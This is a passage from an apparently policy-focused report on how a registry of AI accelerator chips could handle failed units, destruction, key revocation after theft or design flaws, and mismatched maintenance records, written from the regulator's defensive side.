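3. If the unit still answers after a restart, it signs a fresh challenge on a machine that the owner does not control.
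4. The registry enrols the new unit and links the two records.
5. The old unit goes to the manufacturer or an approved destruction site, which confirms its identity independently.
6. The registry closes the old entry when it has proof of return or destruction.

Many failed accelerators can probably still sign. Memory faults caused 155 of the 214 GPU interruptions in Meta's job, and a GPU with bad memory may still have a working security processor. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports that some GPUs "fall off the bus", meaning that the server loses contact with them, and need a manual reset or a reboot. Technicians should therefore try a reset and a reboot before declaring a chip dead.

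A signature identifies the chip but does not show that it is broken, so inspectors should repeat the failed test on a random sample of removed units. If owners kept every unit for 30 days before sending it away, a fleet with 5,000 failures a year would have about 410 in storage at any time. If 100 of the 5,000 reported failures were false, inspectors who tested 200 units, spread over the year, would have about a 98 per cent chance of drawing at least one of the 100.

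The manufacturer can confirm replacements made under warranty. Reuters' sources said that outside China, Nvidia usually replaces a defective GPU during the warranty period, which is normally three years. If the manufacturer requires the old unit back, it can check the unit's identity on arrival. After the warranty ends, the owner has less reason to return a defective unit, so the registry would have to arrange or pay for collection.

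US export law already allows a similar exchange. As of August 2026, eCFR's *§ 740.10 License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)* lets a supplier send replacement parts abroad one for one, provided somebody destroys the old part or promptly returns it. Exporters must keep a certificate of the destruction or return only for some categories, such as military items and explosives detectors. An accelerator registry should require one for every unit. Other parts of the export rules also help determine whether a restricted AI chip can use the exception.

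The exception allows a supplier to replenish an authorised stock of spares abroad, but not to build up a new one. Cui and colleagues project that large systems would need 5 to 20 per cent extra capacity to cope with GPU failures, or 5,000 to 20,000 accelerators for a fleet of 100,000. The registry should enrol spares on delivery, because otherwise the owner could have enough unregistered working chips to fill a second data centre.

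Destruction has to include the die. On Titan, drilling through the faulty part of the card would have left a working GPU that a repairer could move to another board. The destruction site should read the ECID, then crush or shred the package.

### Reusing a retired identity

The registry should never give a retired identifier to a different chip. If the manufacturer repairs a returned accelerator and sells it again, the registry should reopen the original entry under the new owner's name. If the manufacturer moves a working package to a new board, the package keeps its entry and only the board's serial number changes.

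A scrapped accelerator may still contain a working key, and an attacker can damage the chip freely while trying to extract that key. After the registry closes the chip's entry, any signature made with the key should raise an alarm. A buyer or cloud customer who checks only the manufacturer's certificate would still accept the signature, so the manufacturer should revoke the certificate as well.

### A dead chip that cannot sign

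Some chips will not start. An owner could keep a working H100 and hand in a dead, unregistered one, perhaps bought from a repair shop. The registry then has to decide from other evidence whether the dead unit is the one it enrolled.

| Evidence | What it supports | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| ECID read through the test pins | The enrolled die is in this unit | The test circuit may be dead too, or a look-alike may return the number |
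| Tag across the package and board, compared with enrolment photographs | Nobody has separated the enrolled parts | Many existing chips have no tag |
| Serial number and label | The board matches the entry | The owner can move a label or rewrite the board's memory |
| X-ray or opened package | The die has the right design | Another dead chip of the same model looks the same |
| Last signed contact and error records | The registered chip was online until the reported fault | The owner can switch off a healthy chip and forge the records |

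The ECID is the best substitute for a signature because it differs between dead chips of the same model. It is also safer to rely on for a dead chip than for one in a running server, since a laboratory can open the dead unit and confirm that a real die returned the number. If the ECID is unreadable, an intact tag with earlier photographs is the next best evidence. Other evidence is too easy to imitate to justify closing an entry as verified.

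The registry could close such entries as "unverified" and compare the share of each owner's failed chips that end up in this category. Suppose that 5 per cent of failed chips normally cannot be identified. An owner with 500 failures would then have about 25 unverified entries, give or take 5. If an owner had 40, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Inspectors should then visit, though a fire or flood could explain the excess.

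### Revoking one key, a batch or a manufacturer's certificate

To revoke a single key, the manufacturer adds the key's certificate to a public list of certificates that verifiers should reject. On chips that derive keys from their firmware, changing the firmware can produce a new key and leave the old certificate unusable, which the Open Compute Project draft calls deactivation. But the old key returns if the owner restores the old firmware, so the draft warns that permanent revocation needs a separate mechanism, such as a revocation list. The design of that mechanism is outside the draft's scope.

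A batch revocation affects every chip certified by one authority. In the H100's certificate chain, for example, a provisioner certifies individual devices. A thief who stole the provisioner's signing key could certify false devices, and Nvidia would have to revoke the provisioner's certificate. Every genuine chip the provisioner had certified would then fail the usual check.

A registry that stored each chip's public key at enrolment can avoid most of this damage by continuing to accept the keys it enrolled before the theft and refusing new ones from that provisioner.

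The theft is hard to date. If the thief had the key for six months before anyone noticed, and the registry enrolled 10,000 chips a month from that provisioner, the registry would have to recheck 60,000 entries against the factory's records. The stored keys also do not help if the thief copied the chips' own secrets from an injection machine, because his clones would use correctly enrolled keys.

Revoking the manufacturer's root certificate would have the same effect on all its products. The manufacturer could create a new root and recertify the existing public keys from its enrolment records, without changing the secrets in the chips. Until then, a registry with its own list could still check existing chips but could not safely enrol new ones.

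### After a suspected theft

If the registry receives two valid answers under one key from places too far apart for a single chip to have sent both, it can reject the identity, inspect the chip or enrol it again under a new key.

Rejecting the key stops the clone at once, but it also penalises the owner of the genuine chip, who may have had nothing to do with the copying. The registry also still doesn't know where the clone is. An inspection can establish which site has the registered chip, but if the registry does nothing else, the clone remains valid until the visit. For one or a few chips, the best course is to suspend the key and inspect within days. The registry should enrol the chip under a new key only after an inspector has identified it, because otherwise the person with the clone could apply first.

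Some chips may not be able to change their permanent key, particularly if the factory burned it into fuses. If a chip can be given a new key, the replacement is useful only if the attacker cannot get it the same way they got the old one.

In 2017, security chips from the German company Infineon had a flaw that new keys could fix. Infineon's software generated weak keys for RSA, a common signature scheme, so an attacker could calculate some secret keys from the public ones without touching the chip. Estonia used these chips in its national identity cards and suspended the certificates of about 750,000 cards. Holders could load new keys of another type onto the same cards, because the fault was in how the chips made RSA keys. Yubico, which sells security keys for logging in to computers, offered free replacements for affected devices.

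AMD's server processors are a harder case. After the firmware flaws of 2019, AMD tied each key to a firmware version, but the voltage attack on Zen 3 also exposes a chip's keys for future versions. An attacker who had used it on a chip would know the chip's next key before AMD released the update.

If a chip instead made a new random key, the attacker would have to repeat the extraction but not the research. On Zen 3, the extraction would take less than an hour per chip on average. An owner who attacks his own chips also always has physical access to them.

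Intel and AMD offered no fix for TEE.fail, so a registry that accepted only keys from unaffected processors would have to reject every server with an affected processor, even if nobody had attacked it.

Mass revocation could do more harm to honest owners than to cheats. If chips needed a valid licence to connect, as Foster proposes, revoking 100,000 identities could stop 100,000 accelerators. At a rental price of $2.50 an hour, the outage would cost $6 million a day. An unregistered chip in a secret building might keep running. A hostile state could provoke a revocation by extracting and publishing a few keys from a common chip model.

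A less damaging response to a design flaw is to keep the entries open but stop accepting a signature as sufficient proof. The registry could inspect the affected chips more often, require seals or fingerprints, and set a deadline for owners to replace the chips. It should still revoke any individual key that it knows has been copied.

### Recording a mismatch

Records can also conflict without fraud. Wen and colleagues mention repair actions that staff recorded wrongly. *Scalable Structural Estimation of Networked Infrastructure* (2026) used maintenance logs covering 14,344 GPU locations, which had to be cleaned so that each location had at most one GPU at a time. Some installation and removal records overlapped, and staff had moved some GPUs and reused them elsewhere.

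Suppose bad paperwork causes a mismatch in 2 per cent of 5,000 honest replacements, and owners also attempt 50 swaps, all of which cause mismatches. The registry would see 150 mismatches, 100 of them innocent. It should therefore record each mismatch separately from any conclusion about its cause.

| Observation | Common innocent cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | Fault, restart or repair | Try again, then ask for the repair record |
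| Registered chip in the wrong slot | A technician moved it to find a fault | Correct the location after a signed challenge |
| Unknown key in a registered slot | An unreported replacement | Ask for the old unit |
| One key answering in two places | None in normal maintenance | Suspend the key and inspect |

The registry needs to allow a reasonable time for an explanation. Cui and colleagues describe a single GPU error that made a server unavailable for 23 hours. Salpekar and colleagues report that finding the cause of some calculation errors took several days.

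Operators already handle uncertain hardware alerts in a similar way. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) describes a system in which staff respond to a confident prediction of GPU failure by moving work off the suspect server, then running diagnostics and inspecting the hardware, because the prediction is not proof. A registry could likewise suspend an entry and request the chip without accusing its owner of anything.

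Each mismatch record should include the time, the check that failed, the answer received, the owner's explanation and the evidence for it. Nobody should overwrite the original entry. If the owner cannot explain the mismatch by the deadline, its status should be "unexplained", and an inspector should decide what happens next.

Repeated failures are often more informative than one severe failure. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) reports a server that lost contact with a GPU three times in ten months, and recommends that operators track each machine's history. If one server repeatedly loses contact with a chip and the same chip returns each time, that suggests faulty hardware. A swap is much more likely if one owner's chips stop responding in many servers and the old chips never arrive for inspection.
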